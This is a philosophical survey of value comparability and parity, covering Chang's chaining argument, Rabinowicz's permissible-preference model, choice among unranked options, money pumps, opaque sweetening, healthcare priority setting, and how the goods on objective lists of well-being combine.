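Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, then with the next, and eventually with Michelangelo. But by assumption, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative, so they must stand in some fourth relation.

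Chang limits the premise in two ways. First, it covers only changes in a single dimension, and a long run of small changes sometimes brings in a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises by small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, the lawyer at some point joins the very rich, which may matter in its own right. Second, the premise has to hold for only one series that brings in no new value, and the series of sculptors seems to be one.

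The other limit matters more for ranking people. The premise holds only where an evaluator can balance one dimension against another, and it fails where the ranking depends entirely on a rule such as dominance. Suppose two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in another. Neither state dominates the other, so the two states are incomparable under dominance alone. If the 9 in the second state rises to 10, that state dominates the first. A small change can therefore turn incomparability into comparability, and reversing it restores the incomparability. Someone who ranks people by dominance alone therefore cannot use the chaining argument to show that Ana and Ben are on a par.

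### Is the chain a heap paradox?

The chaining argument looks like an ancient fallacy. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Arguments of this kind, often about heaps of sand, fail because words like "rich" and "heap" are vague. Chang replies that some arguments of the same form are sound. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number in the series 0, 1, 2, 3 is a natural number. The chaining argument is a fallacy only if it depends on vagueness, and Chang argues that the comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo is not a borderline case, partly on the grounds that people cannot settle hard comparisons by decree.

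Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, accepts that claim for the sake of argument and shows that it does not remove the danger. Mozart and Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable while the vagueness lies further down the series. Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart, sculptors near Michelangelo are definitely incomparable with Mozart, and some mediocre sculptors in between are borderline cases. The premise would then seem compelling for the same reason as the claim that one pound cannot make anybody rich.

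Chang argues that "comparable" cannot be vague unless parity exists. If it is definite that none of the usual three relations holds, only a fourth could leave it unsettled whether the items are comparable. But in Elson's picture it is not definite that none of the three holds for the mediocre sculptors, because it is unclear whether they are worse than Mozart. Broome's collapsing principle would rule out this vagueness, but defenders of parity can hardly welcome it, because it applies wherever it is false that either item is better and so would give the zone of parity sharp boundaries too.

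Someone who believes in incomparability could instead say that comparability ends at an exact point in the series. The argument is then no longer a fallacy, but its premise simply denies that such a point exists. As Elson says, the argument would depend entirely on defending the premise, and the chain of sculptors would add nothing. Andersson (2016) also suspects, in *Parity and Comparability*, that the premise begs the question, and adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability.

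Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. The argument about pounds must have gone wrong somewhere, because everyone knows that a millionaire is rich, but nobody can say with the same confidence that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. The chaining argument's conclusion may therefore be true, even though the argument gives doubters no good reason to accept it.

### Where trade-offs begin

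Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that the premise is false. He gives careers scores for salary and working environment:

| | Salary | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Career A | 10 | 5 |
| Career B | 5 | 10 |
| Career C | 1 | 5 |

C is worse than B in both salary and environment, so they can be ranked without weighing one against the other. But if C's salary is raised step by step towards A's, then once it passes 5, the improved career is better than B in salary and worse in environment. Although only salary has changed, comparing the two careers now requires a trade-off between salary and environment, and whether such a trade-off is possible is the point in dispute. Boot adds that Talentlessi may be worse than Mozart in every respect that counts towards creativity, in which case comparing them shows nothing about trade-offs either.

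Chang restricts the premise to cases of balancing in order to meet this kind of objection. The series would have to start with a career that is better than B in one dimension but clearly worse overall. Boot replies that if the career pays only a few cents more than B, people can ignore the difference and rank the careers by environment alone. He calls it a fallacy to infer from such cases that larger differences can be weighed too. But Chang could choose a career that pays enough more than B to matter and has a far worse environment. Most people would probably still rank it below B, and they would have made a real trade-off.

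Even so, a trade-off that ranks lopsided cases may fail to rank closer ones. Suppose that any weight on salary from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable, with the rest going to environment. A career that scores 6 for salary and 5 for environment ranks below B on every acceptable weight. If its salary score rises, this stays true until the score passes about 7.1, after which B leads on only some of the acceptable weights. One small step can therefore end a clear ranking, even where people can balance the dimensions, though the calculation does not settle whether the two careers are then incomparable, on a par or in a vague zone. Chang must also accept that a small step can end a ranking, because somewhere in the series of sculptors "worse than Mozart" must change to "on a par with Mozart". The premise is that such a step can end betterness but not comparability, which is plausible only to someone who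 already thinks that there may be a fourth relation.

In later work, Chang says that the case for parity must be made piecemeal, and that the most persuasive arguments will probably identify philosophical roles that only parity can fill. Making such arguments requires a clear account of what parity is.

### Parity as permission to prefer either

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, offers one without relying on the chaining argument. He starts from the fitting-attitudes account of value, which goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano and holds that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. On this account, one item is better than another if people ought to prefer it. The philosopher Joshua Gert saw that the account leaves room for further relations if it distinguishes attitudes that people ought to have from attitudes that they merely may have. Rabinowicz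 develops the idea as follows, for people who are familiar with both items:

- *x* is better than *y* if people ought to prefer *x*.
- *x* and *y* are equally good if people ought to be indifferent between them.
- *x* and *y* are on a par if it is permissible to prefer *x* and also permissible to prefer *y*.
- *x* and *y* are incomparable if people ought neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent.

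A preference here is a disposition to choose one item for reasons. An indifferent person has weighed the reasons, found them equally strong and would happily take either item. A person with no attitude sees reasons on both sides but has not managed to weigh them against each other, and may still have to choose. If one reasonable person may prefer Ana's better health and another may prefer Ben's greater knowledge, Ana and Ben are on a par in how well off they are.

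Gert's model gave each item a range of permissible strengths of preference, and one item was better than another only if its whole range lay above the other's. Rabinowicz shows that this rule cannot be right. Suppose a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa are each better with a $100 bonus, but neither trip with the bonus is better than the other trip without it. Of the two trips without the bonus, let Australia be the one whose range reaches at least as high. The range for Australia with the bonus lies wholly above the range for Australia without it, and so wholly above the range for South Africa without it. Gert's rule then implies that Australia with the bonus is better than South Africa without it, which contradicts the assumption.

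Rabinowicz therefore considers whole orderings of the items. One item is better than another if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering. Australia with the bonus ranks above Australia without it in all of them, but some put Australia above South Africa and others put South Africa above Australia. The method resembles Sen's test of whether one option ranks higher under every acceptable set of weights, except that a permissible ordering may leave some pairs unranked. Without unranked pairs, the model could not distinguish parity from incomparability.

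The model also gives a complete list of the possible relations between two items. A person might prefer *x*, prefer *y*, be indifferent, or have no attitude. Each of these four attitudes is either permissible or not, and at least one must be permissible, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations.

| Permissible attitudes | Relation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Only preferring *x* | *x* is better | 1 |
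| Only preferring *y* | *x* is worse | 1 |
| Only indifference | equally good | 1 |
| Only having no attitude | incomparable | 1 |
| Preferring *x* and preferring *y*, with or without the other two attitudes | on a par | 4 |
| Any other combination | mostly unnamed | 7 |

One of the seven permits people to prefer *x* or to be indifferent, but not to prefer *y*. Rabinowicz says that *x* is then at least as good as *y*, although it is neither better nor equally good. Some of the fifteen may have no real instances. For example, there may be no cases where either preference is permissible but indifference is not. David Braddon-Mitchell proposed analytic and continental philosophy as such a case, since one may reasonably prefer either, but it seems irrational to be indifferent. It is also hard to find items of the same kind that are incomparable in this sense. Rabinowicz mentions a parent who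 must choose which child to save, for whom both preference and indifference seem wrong, but wonders whether they are irrational or only immoral.

### Objections and a rival definition

Johan Gustafsson objected in 2013 that this account breaks a symmetry between value and preference. Preference corresponds to "better" and indifference to "equally good", but parity corresponds to no single attitude, only to a permission to have either of two opposite preferences. Gustafsson proposed that two things are on a par if people ought to hold them in "preferential parity", a further attitude alongside preference and indifference. Rossi (2016) disputes his arguments in *Value and Preference Relations*. The symmetry is attractively tidy, but Gustafsson's proposal obliges people to have an attitude that few would recognise in themselves, and it no longer explains parity in terms of familiar preferences.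 This would trouble Chang less, because she has argued from the start that parity shows the usual list of preference attitudes to be incomplete.

A different worry is that someone who prefers Mozart may simply be judging that Mozart is better, which is false if the two artists are on a par. Rabinowicz avoids this by treating preferences as dispositions to choose. In *Value Relations Revisited* (2012), he admits that the earlier model faces several objections and tries to meet them by reinterpreting preference.

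Rabinowicz reports that Erik Carlson defines parity using only "better" and its converse, "worse". Carlson calls A "almost better" than B if A is not better than B, but either everything better than A is also better than B, or everything worse than B is also worse than A. A and B are then on a par if neither is better than the other, but some third item is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other.

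Suppose the only options are a clarinet career and a series of legal careers that differ in pay. A legal career is better than the clarinet career if it pays more than $100,000, and not otherwise. The legal career that pays exactly $100,000 is then almost better than the clarinet career, because it is not better but every better-paid one is. It is also better than a legal career that pays $80,000. If the clarinet career is not better than the $80,000 legal career either, these two are on a par. The definition keeps part of the idea behind the chaining argument, since it connects items through others that are easier to compare with them.

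Carlson's definition of parity does not always agree with Rabinowicz's, which is based on preferences. If there are only two items and it is permissible to prefer either to the other, they are on a par for Rabinowicz but not for Carlson, because there is no third item. If a third item is better than one of them, and that is the only betterness relation among the three, Carlson's definition makes the first two on a par even if it is impermissible to prefer either to the other. His definition therefore suits large collections of options better than small ones.

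Parity could still be a fourth relation even if "better" is enough to define it. Chang (2005) makes a similar point in reply to Gert in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*: one could describe red as the colour that is not blue, green, orange and so on, and red would still be a colour like the others.

### Why parity is not a tie

A relation is transitive if it carries over from one pair to the next. If Tom is taller than Dick and Dick is taller than Harry, then Tom is taller than Harry. Being equally good is transitive as well, but parity is not. Parfit gives an example with three lives that someone might lead, which a defender of parity can describe in these terms:

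1. Being a fairly successful writer is on a par with being a doctor.
2. Being a doctor is on a par with being a slightly more successful writer.
3. Being a slightly more successful writer is better than being a fairly successful one.

If parity were transitive, the two writers' lives would be on a par, and neither would be better.

An index that gives each life a single number cannot represent parity by giving the lives equal numbers. The doctor would need the same number as both the fairly successful writer and the more successful one, so the two writers would have equal numbers even though one has the better life. The doctor also has no correct place in a ranked list. If the doctor is placed level with one writer, the comparison with the other is wrong, and if the doctor is placed between them, both comparisons are wrong.

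Suppose the prize judges record the first poet and the novelist as tied. Any extra merit breaks a tie, so the second poet, who is slightly better than the first, would have to beat the novelist. If the first poet and the novelist are instead on a par, the second poet's small advantage over the first need not determine how the second poet compares with the novelist.

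## Rational choice between options that are not ranked

The prize judges cannot record the first poet and the novelist as tied, but they still have to give somebody the prize. A partial ranking rules out every candidate who is worse than another. The judges must then choose from those who remain, and philosophers disagree about whether reason can support that choice.

### The best option and the unbeaten option

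Amartya Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but two unranked options can both be maximal although neither is optimal. *Reason and Justice* (Sen, 2016) gives the example of Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After reasoning as far as possible, Ashraf cannot say that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse, so he has no optimal choice. But preventing either attack is better than preventing neither, so both choices are maximal and he has no excuse for doing nothing.

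Optimisation is the view that only an optimal option can be a justified choice. If incommensurable options are common, this view leaves people with few justified choices. Sen defends maximisation, which requires only a maximal option. One of his reasons, given in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. He calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or thought might close it, and assertive if the reasoning concludes that the options cannot be ranked. In the legend of Buridan's ass, a donkey starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. The gap was tentative because one haystack probably was better, but eating either would have been better than starving.

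Ruth Chang's comparativism falls between the two views. It holds that only a positive relation between the options can justify a choice, so the chosen option must be better than the others, equally good or on a par with them. The three views differ only when neither option is better and they are not equally good:

| How two options compare | Optimisation | Maximisation | Comparativism |
|---|---|---|---|
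| One is better | choose the better | choose the better | choose the better |
| Equally good | either | either | either |
| On a par | neither is justified | either | either |
| Incomparable | neither is justified | either | neither is justified |

Joseph Raz defends the permissive answer in the last row by arguing that there are reasons for each option, so either choice rests on reason. A comparativist can reply that those reasons do not favour one option over the other. The disagreement has few practical consequences if incomparable options are as rare as they seem. But suppose Rabinowicz's parent can save only one of two children, and the two rescues are incomparable. Comparativism then implies that the parent cannot justifiably choose either child over the other. That is hard to accept, and a comparativist would do better to say that the two rescues are equally good or on a par.

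If the comparison is vague, it may also be indeterminate which choice is justified. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, objects that choosing arbitrarily would then always be rational. This is a practical version of the objection that people cannot settle hard comparisons by decree.

### A series of permitted swaps

Maximisation judges one choice at a time, and this exposes it to an objection about series of choices. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a cycle of trades that works like this for a lawyer who cannot rank law against music:

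1. She swaps her legal career for a musical one. Neither is better, so she may.
2. She pays ten cents to swap the musical career for a slightly better one, which is worth more to her than ten cents.
3. She swaps the better musical career for her old legal career. Again neither is better, so she may.

She is back where she began but ten cents poorer, and she could repeat the same trades. Such a series is called a money pump. She can also end up worse off without paying anyone. If she turns down law for music and later swaps music for a slightly worse legal career, she ends up with a worse career than the one she turned down. Maximisation permits each of these choices, and so does comparativism if the careers are on a par.

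However, the lawyer does not have to make the first and third swaps. Someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has a reason to make every trade in the cycle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Bales and colleagues suggest that people might avoid the money pump by making plans or by taking their past choices into account. For example, the lawyer could refuse any swap that leaves her worse off than a position she has already given up. This rule would stop her at the third step, because her old career minus ten cents is worse than her old career.

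The rule works, but it makes her present choice depend on options she no longer has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three attempts to explain why the past should matter. Nien-hê Hsieh (2007) argues that the reasons for taking up a career are also reasons against constantly switching. A career succeeds only if the person stays with it, and people who choose music may come to care more about what music offers, so they no longer compare law with it in the same way. This is convincing for careers and friendships, but a person who swaps one holiday voucher for another has no such reason to stop.

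John Broome agrees that choosing something can make it more valuable but doubts that it always does. In his view, a person who chooses law over music has also decided in favour of law over any worse musical career. They may change their mind later, provided they repudiate the earlier choice, but endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling. Broome accepts that people who change their minds may end up worse off than they could have been, but denies that this alone makes them irrational. His answer therefore does not prevent the loss, since someone who sincerely repudiated a choice every week could lose ten cents on every round.

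Chang answers that choosing can create a reason. Most reasons are "given", meaning that they hold whatever the person has decided. A snake in the grass, for example, gives a person a reason to stand still. When two options are on a par, the given reasons do not determine the choice, but the person can create a "will-based" reason to stick with one option by committing to it. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang makes this part of a wider "activist" view, on which rational people sometimes create reasons as well as discovering and responding to them. Will-based reasons count only when given reasons do not determine the choice, so nobody can make a foolish act reasonable by willing it. But the lawyer is protected only if she commits to her choice. If she picks music on a whim, she has no will-based reason to refuse the next swap.

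### A small bonus under uncertainty

People often have to choose without knowing what an option will bring. Hare (2010) discovered a puzzle about such choices in *Take the sugar*. Suppose someone has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and an extra dollar with either would not change that. A fair coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains the skiing voucher and which contains the beach voucher. Someone else then adds a dollar to the larger box.

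| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box | skiing + $1 | beach + $1 |
| Take the small box | beach | skiing |

Hare leans towards the view that the person must take the large box. The dollar is a reason to take it, and the person knows of no reason to take the small one. The large box also offers better prospects, because it gives an even chance of each holiday with a dollar, and the small one gives the same chances without a dollar. If there were only one box, containing one of the two vouchers, and the person could take it with or without a dollar, it would be irrational to leave the dollar. That choice offers the same chances of each outcome as the choice between the large and small boxes.

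Under Hare's theory, prospectism, an act is permissible if it has the highest expected value on at least one coherent way of filling in the missing preferences. Suppose skiing is worth 10, the beach 50 and the dollar 1. The large box is then worth ½ × 11 + ½ × 51 = 31, and the small one ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 30. Swapping the values of the holidays leaves both totals unchanged. The large box's expected value always exceeds the small one's by the average of what the dollar adds to each holiday, so prospectism never permits choosing the small box. Rabinowicz's permissible orderings give the same result if each ranks gambles by expected value.

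The opposing argument considers heads and tails separately. If the coin landed heads, the large box contains skiing and a dollar and the small one contains the beach holiday, and the person has no preference between these. The person also has no preference if it landed tails. The person therefore knows in advance that the large box will not turn out to be better. Bales and colleagues conclude that the small box is permissible, because an act is permissible if its outcome is not worse than the alternatives in any possible state of the world. Rabinowicz calls this principle complementary dominance.

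Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same conclusion with a case about charity. A donor can pay for meals for homeless people or for an arts programme in a poor school, and the two gifts are on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other's to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. By driving east, the donor could also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Prospectism requires the donor to go east. Schoenfield thinks that either direction is permissible, because the donor is certain that going east will not produce a better outcome. In Schoenfield's view, expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, and a theory that requires going east makes a fetish of expected value.

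Bales and colleagues also argue against the claim that the dollar is a decisive reason. In their counterexample, a charity offers two boxes to someone who has lost everything in a fire. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss determines which voucher goes in which box. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, a suit is added to each box, and the left-hand box has the casual voucher. The person wants this combination of suit and casual voucher far more than any other. Both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right-hand one has a dollar, yet the person should take the left-hand box. Counting reasons item by item is therefore unreliable, but the example does not undermine the argument from prospects, because only the left-hand box offers a chance of the best combination.

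Francis and Gustafsson defend the view that the person must take the bonus. They first reject the idea that people may defer to what they would prefer if they could see inside the boxes. Suppose one gamble pays skiing plus a dollar on heads and skiing alone on tails, and another pays the reverse. Anyone who knew how the coin landed would prefer one gamble, but before the toss a person should be indifferent. Rabinowicz made the same point in 2022. Deferring to an informed self is therefore not always right, and Schoenfield's side has to explain why it is right when that self would have no preference.

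Their positive argument starts from the simpler claim that if a fair coin decides between an apple and poison, it should not matter which side brings the apple. The same goes for an orange and poison. The argument then considers four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| Gamble 2 | poison | orange | apple |
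| Gamble 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| Gamble 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping poison with a fruit, so a rational person is indifferent between neighbours, and therefore between the first and the last. Those two differ only in which state brings the apple and which the orange, so the person should not care which side of a coin brings which fruit, even if they cannot rank the two fruits. The same holds for the holidays. The small box is therefore as good as an imaginary box that gives skiing on heads and the beach on tails. The large box is better than that imaginary box by a dollar however the coin lands, so it is also better than the small one.

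The proof assumes that indifference and preference are transitive and that people can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory must violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that people should not prefer one option to another that never does worse. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, also favors choosing the option with the bonus.

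Prospectism has an awkward consequence of its own, though. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, finds the usual arguments for permitting the small box unconvincing but points out that prospectism can require people to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. This happens in the following case, where the three states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
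|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | skiing + $1 | beach | skiing |
| Gamble B | skiing + 1¢ | skiing + $1.01 | beach + 1¢ |

A is better in the first state, and the person has no preference in the other two. But B offers the same chances of the same prizes, each with an extra cent, so prospectism requires B. Doody thinks that choosing A must at least be permissible. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for permitting A would also support preferring it, and that always preferring such gambles leads to cyclic preferences.

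The case for taking the bonus is stronger when the choice is repeated. Someone who played Hare's game a hundred times would get roughly the same mix of holidays from either box, but would also get a hundred dollars by always choosing the large one. This argument matters less to a donor who makes one gift than to a hospital or employer that makes similar decisions every week.

### Choosing between applicants and patients

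Suppose an employer judges applicants by research and teaching and has no agreed weights for the two, so that only dominance ranks them.

| | Research | Teaching | Order of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara | 8 | 3 | first |
| Emil | 5 | 7 | second |
| Fay | 8 | 5 | third |

Fay is better than Dara, and Emil is unranked against both. If the employer treats unranked applicants as tied and breaks ties by date of application, Emil beats Fay and then Dara beats Emil. Dara gets the job, although Fay is just as good at research and better at teaching. This could not happen with real ties, because if Emil were exactly as good as both others, Dara and Fay would be equally good too. The employer can avoid the mistake by first removing everyone who is worse than another applicant, then using a tie-breaker between Emil and Fay.

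A small advantage breaks a tie between equally good options but need not decide between unranked ones. In an example from Bales and colleagues, someone can save only one of their parents and would be offered free grief counselling if one parent died but not if the other did. Few people would let the counselling decide whom to save.

A lottery suits both ties and unranked pairs, but for slightly different reasons. Patients with equal claims to a treatment should arguably have equal chances of getting it. If their claims are unranked, we can say only that neither is stronger, which makes a lottery permissible but does not show that the chances must be equal. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, defend lotteries between tied patients as a way to stay impartial and reject letting a secondary consideration decide. *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy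 when allocating resources* extends the case for lotteries to drugs for rare diseases when the options are on a par or the comparison is indeterminate, and argues that lotteries are better than first come, first served.

Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, gives public deliberation a larger role. Some writers on health care want fixed criteria, such as cost-effectiveness or special concern for the severely ill, to decide who gets scarce resources, while others prefer a fair process of public reasoning. Herlitz combines the two by using the process to choose among options that the criteria leave unranked. He uses "incommensurable" broadly enough to include vague comparisons, so his proposal does not depend on whether Raz or Broome is right.

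Herlitz argues that this works better than using criteria that rank sets of options as equally good, and the small-improvement test suggests why. Suppose a health authority must choose between a programme that greatly helps a few severely ill patients and one that slightly helps a great many others. If the programmes were exactly equal, a one per cent fall in the cost of either would settle the choice, regardless of the public's deliberation. If they are unranked, the fall in cost may leave the choice open. The authority could add another criterion to complete the ranking, but it would have to give that criterion a weight, and the lack of an agreed weight may be what left the programmes unranked.

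Deliberation may also uncover a reason that closes a gap in the ranking, if the gap is tentative in Sen's sense. A lottery cannot do this, so an authority that draws lots too early may miss the better option. If the gap remains after discussion, the authority can choose by vote or by lot. It should be more hesitant to rely on Chang's will-based reasons. A person who commits to a musical career creates a reason for their own life, but an official's commitment to one group of patients gives the other group no reason to accept the result.

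Broome's point about repudiation applies more strongly to such an authority than to a private person. If the authority funds the programme for the severely ill this year and next year replaces it with a slightly worse version of the programme it turned down, the public gets less than it could have had from the start. By Broome's reasoning, the authority must either keep to its first decision or openly repudiate it.

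## Objective lists and how their goods combine

A health authority has reason to vote or draw lots only after it has tried to rank its options. Ranking options that affect people's lives requires a view about what makes a life go well. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. But a list does not settle how its items combine, so two people who agree on every item can still disagree about which of two lives is better.

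### What is on the lists

Derek Parfit gave objective-list theories their name in *Reasons and Persons* and mentioned some likely items without endorsing them. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood 2015) sets out Parfit's items and James Griffin's list from *Well-Being* (1986). The legal philosopher John Finnis had already proposed seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Thomas Hurka names five goods in a 2011 book for general readers, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Best Things in Life*. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) and Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* give more recent lists.

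| | Goods |
|---|---|
| Finnis | life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Parfit | developing one's abilities, knowledge, awareness of true beauty |
| Griffin | accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations |
| Hurka | pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue, friendship |
| Fletcher | achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
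| Hooker | pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy |

Friendship and knowledge each appear on five of the six lists, though the names vary. To test a candidate such as achievement, Hooker imagines two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more achievement. If the life with more achievement is better for the person who lives it, and no difference in pleasure or friendship explains why, achievement belongs on the list. Such lives are easy to imagine, because people obsessed with a goal often sacrifice friendships to reach it.

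The test does not settle every case. Hooker leaves out moral virtue, partly because people feel sorry for someone whose life lacks friendship or pleasure but not for someone who fails to live morally. They might withhold their sympathy only because they think bad people deserve to do badly, so Hooker draws the conclusion tentatively. Fletcher includes virtue but suggests that knowledge may not have to be listed separately. When knowledge benefits someone, the benefit may be the achievement of finding out what they set out to discover, in which case listing both knowledge and achievement would count it twice.

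### Adding the goods up

Fletcher's list comes without weights, and Fletcher leaves open whether a good life needs a minimum of any item. To see how much this leaves undecided, suppose that two people have these scores out of ten:

| | Knowledge | Friendship | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hugo | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. With equal weights, Greta is better off by 19 to 18. If the weights add up to one, she leads when the weight on pleasure is below 3/8, and Hugo leads when it is above. The rule is appealing because a gain in any good always raises the total, and a large enough gain in one good can make up for a loss in another.

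Double counting can change who ranks higher. Fletcher lists happiness separately from pleasure. If Greta also scores 1 for happiness and Hugo 6, the totals become 20 and 24, and Hugo is better off. Someone who splits an item in two and keeps equal weights has doubled its importance, perhaps without noticing.

The counterexamples to the weighted sum are very lopsided lives. Pummer (2017) considers, in *Lopsided Lives*, lives with no pleasure and a great deal of pain but enormous amounts of knowledge, friendship and other goods. If the goods simply add up, enough knowledge would make such a life arbitrarily good, however agonising it was. Pummer finds it more plausible that enough pain limits how good a life without pleasure can be. Scores out of ten hide the problem because they cap knowledge at ten points. If knowledge itself has no upper limit, this cap is a substantial claim that its value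 is limited.

### Putting one good first

Another way to stop knowledge from outweighing agony is to give freedom from pain strict priority. Griffin calls this "trumping", which means that any amount of one good is worth more than any amount of another. The other goods then matter only when two people tie on the good that trumps them. If knowledge trumps the other goods, Greta is better off than Hugo, and if pleasure does, Hugo is better off. The rule is attractive because it needs no exchange rate between goods and because some comparisons seem one-sided. In Chang's example, the use of one's limbs, even of just a little finger, might outrank any amount of eating chocolate.

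Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, offers a counterexample to the view that virtue trumps pleasure. On that view, a virtuous person in unremitting agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and that life would be worse if the person were slightly less virtuous but ecstatic. Hurka doubts strict priority in general, because whatever makes pleasure good at all also suggests it is good enough to outweigh other goods sometimes.

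Griffin's weaker form of priority, "discontinuity", avoids this result. A large enough amount of one good outranks any amount of another, but smaller amounts can be outweighed. Hooker allows that passive pleasures, such as savouring a drink before bed, might rank lower in this way, so that no number of them would be worth choosing over a significant amount of friendship or achievement.

The difficulty arises when there is just enough of the higher good to outrank any amount of the lower one. Suppose that ten years of friendship outrank any number of bedtime drinks, but that a million drinks outrank ten years less a day. Even a billion drinks would not outrank the full ten years. If every drink adds the same value, the last day of friendship must be worth more than 999 million drinks, which is absurd.

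A defender can reply that each further drink adds less than the one before, so that the total value of drinks never passes a ceiling. Pummer considers such ceilings for goods other than pleasure and objects that they make huge differences almost irrelevant. In one of Pummer's examples, these goods can never add more than 1,000 to a life's score. An increase from 5 to 200 units adds 699, but an increase from 500 to 20 million adds less than 0.01. This result is less troubling than the absurd value of the last day, because many people already believe that a good matters less to someone who has plenty of it, and a ceiling is an extreme case of that belief.

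### Balance and combination

Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, describes a balancing rule, based on the same belief, under which a good counts for more the less of it a person has had compared with other goods. For someone with much pleasure and little knowledge, a little more knowledge adds more benefit than a lot more pleasure. Hooker agrees that each good has diminishing benefits and uses this to argue that friendship is not simply a kind of achievement. A first friendship would add a great deal to a life already full of achievements, but it would add little if it were just one more achievement.

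One formula with this effect is to add up the square roots of the scores. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, compare a life that scores 49 in each of two goods with one that scores 100 in the first and nothing in the second. The lopsided life has the higher total, 100 against 98, but adding the square roots puts the balanced life ahead, 14 to 10. Under the same formula, Hugo scores about 7.35 and Greta scores 7. The Human Development Index uses a geometric mean, which also favours balance. Under the square-root formula, enough pleasure can still make up for having nothing else. A life with 400 units of pleasure and no knowledge scores 20, which beats the balanced life's 14. Hurka concedes that even a balancing rule might count a life of immense pleasure and no other goods as ideal.

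A stronger rule treats balance as a good in itself. Hedden and Muñoz suggest this to defend dominance against Chang's example of a life that extra pleasure makes unbalanced. In their illustration, a life's score for balance is minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning. A life with 50 of each has no gap and keeps its total of 100. A life with 100 of pleasure and 50 of meaning loses 100 points for imbalance, which reduces its total from 150 to 50. Giving up half the pleasure in that life would therefore double its total, even though the only gain is balance. Chang would accept that such a loss can improve a life. Those who find this incredible can use diminishing benefits instead, since under that rule more of a good never makes a life worse.

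Hurka contrasts well-roundedness, the view that balance improves a life, with the view that a person should concentrate on one good, no matter which, and achieve as much of it as possible. If only the highest score matters, Greta's life is better than Hugo's, because her highest score is 9 and his is 6. Hurka finds both views plausible at first sight. The dispute is about which pattern is better in itself, so it remains even when spreading one's efforts would achieve just as much in total.

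G. E. Moore's more general principle of organic unities holds that the value of a whole may be more or less than the sum of the values of its parts. Parfit applied it to well-being when he suggested that knowledge and love may have no value without any pleasure, and that pleasure in many other things has no value either. On this view, what is good for a person is to have knowledge or love while strongly wanting it.

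Hurka points out that the pleasure must be of the right kind. Someone who reads poetry with indifference while enjoying a piece of chocolate has both pleasure and poetry but gets no bonus for combining them. The bonus therefore cannot be calculated from Hugo's three sixes alone, because it also depends on whether he enjoys his friendships or only his meals.

Hooker argues against the strongest version of this view, on which neither part has any value alone. Suppose Ajay discovers a drink he can savour every night. This pleasure has nothing to do with his projects or relationships, but he still seems slightly better off. In another of Hooker's examples, a woman resents a relationship for years and then realises that it was a blessing. It had benefited her all along, and would have even if she had never realised it. These cases suggest that each part has some value of its own, though combining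 them may still add a bonus.

### Minimums, and judgement without a rule

Greta's life may seem worse than Hugo's simply because it contains so little pleasure. Ranking lives by their weakest good gives this result, since Hugo's lowest score is 6 and Greta's is 1. But this rule gives no weight to any other good, so it also ranks a person who scores only 2 in each good above Greta, although Greta's knowledge and friendships are far richer and she has only slightly less pleasure.

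A milder rule sets a floor, as Martha Nussbaum does for capabilities. Suppose that a life's total cannot exceed 10 unless its score for pleasure is at least 2. Greta's total is then 10. It stays at 10 if her pleasure score rises to just below 2, but jumps to 20 if that score reaches 2. Pummer calls this "hypersensitivity", because a trivial difference in pleasure or pain makes a large difference to how well a life goes. If the other goods had no upper limit, the jump could be arbitrarily large.

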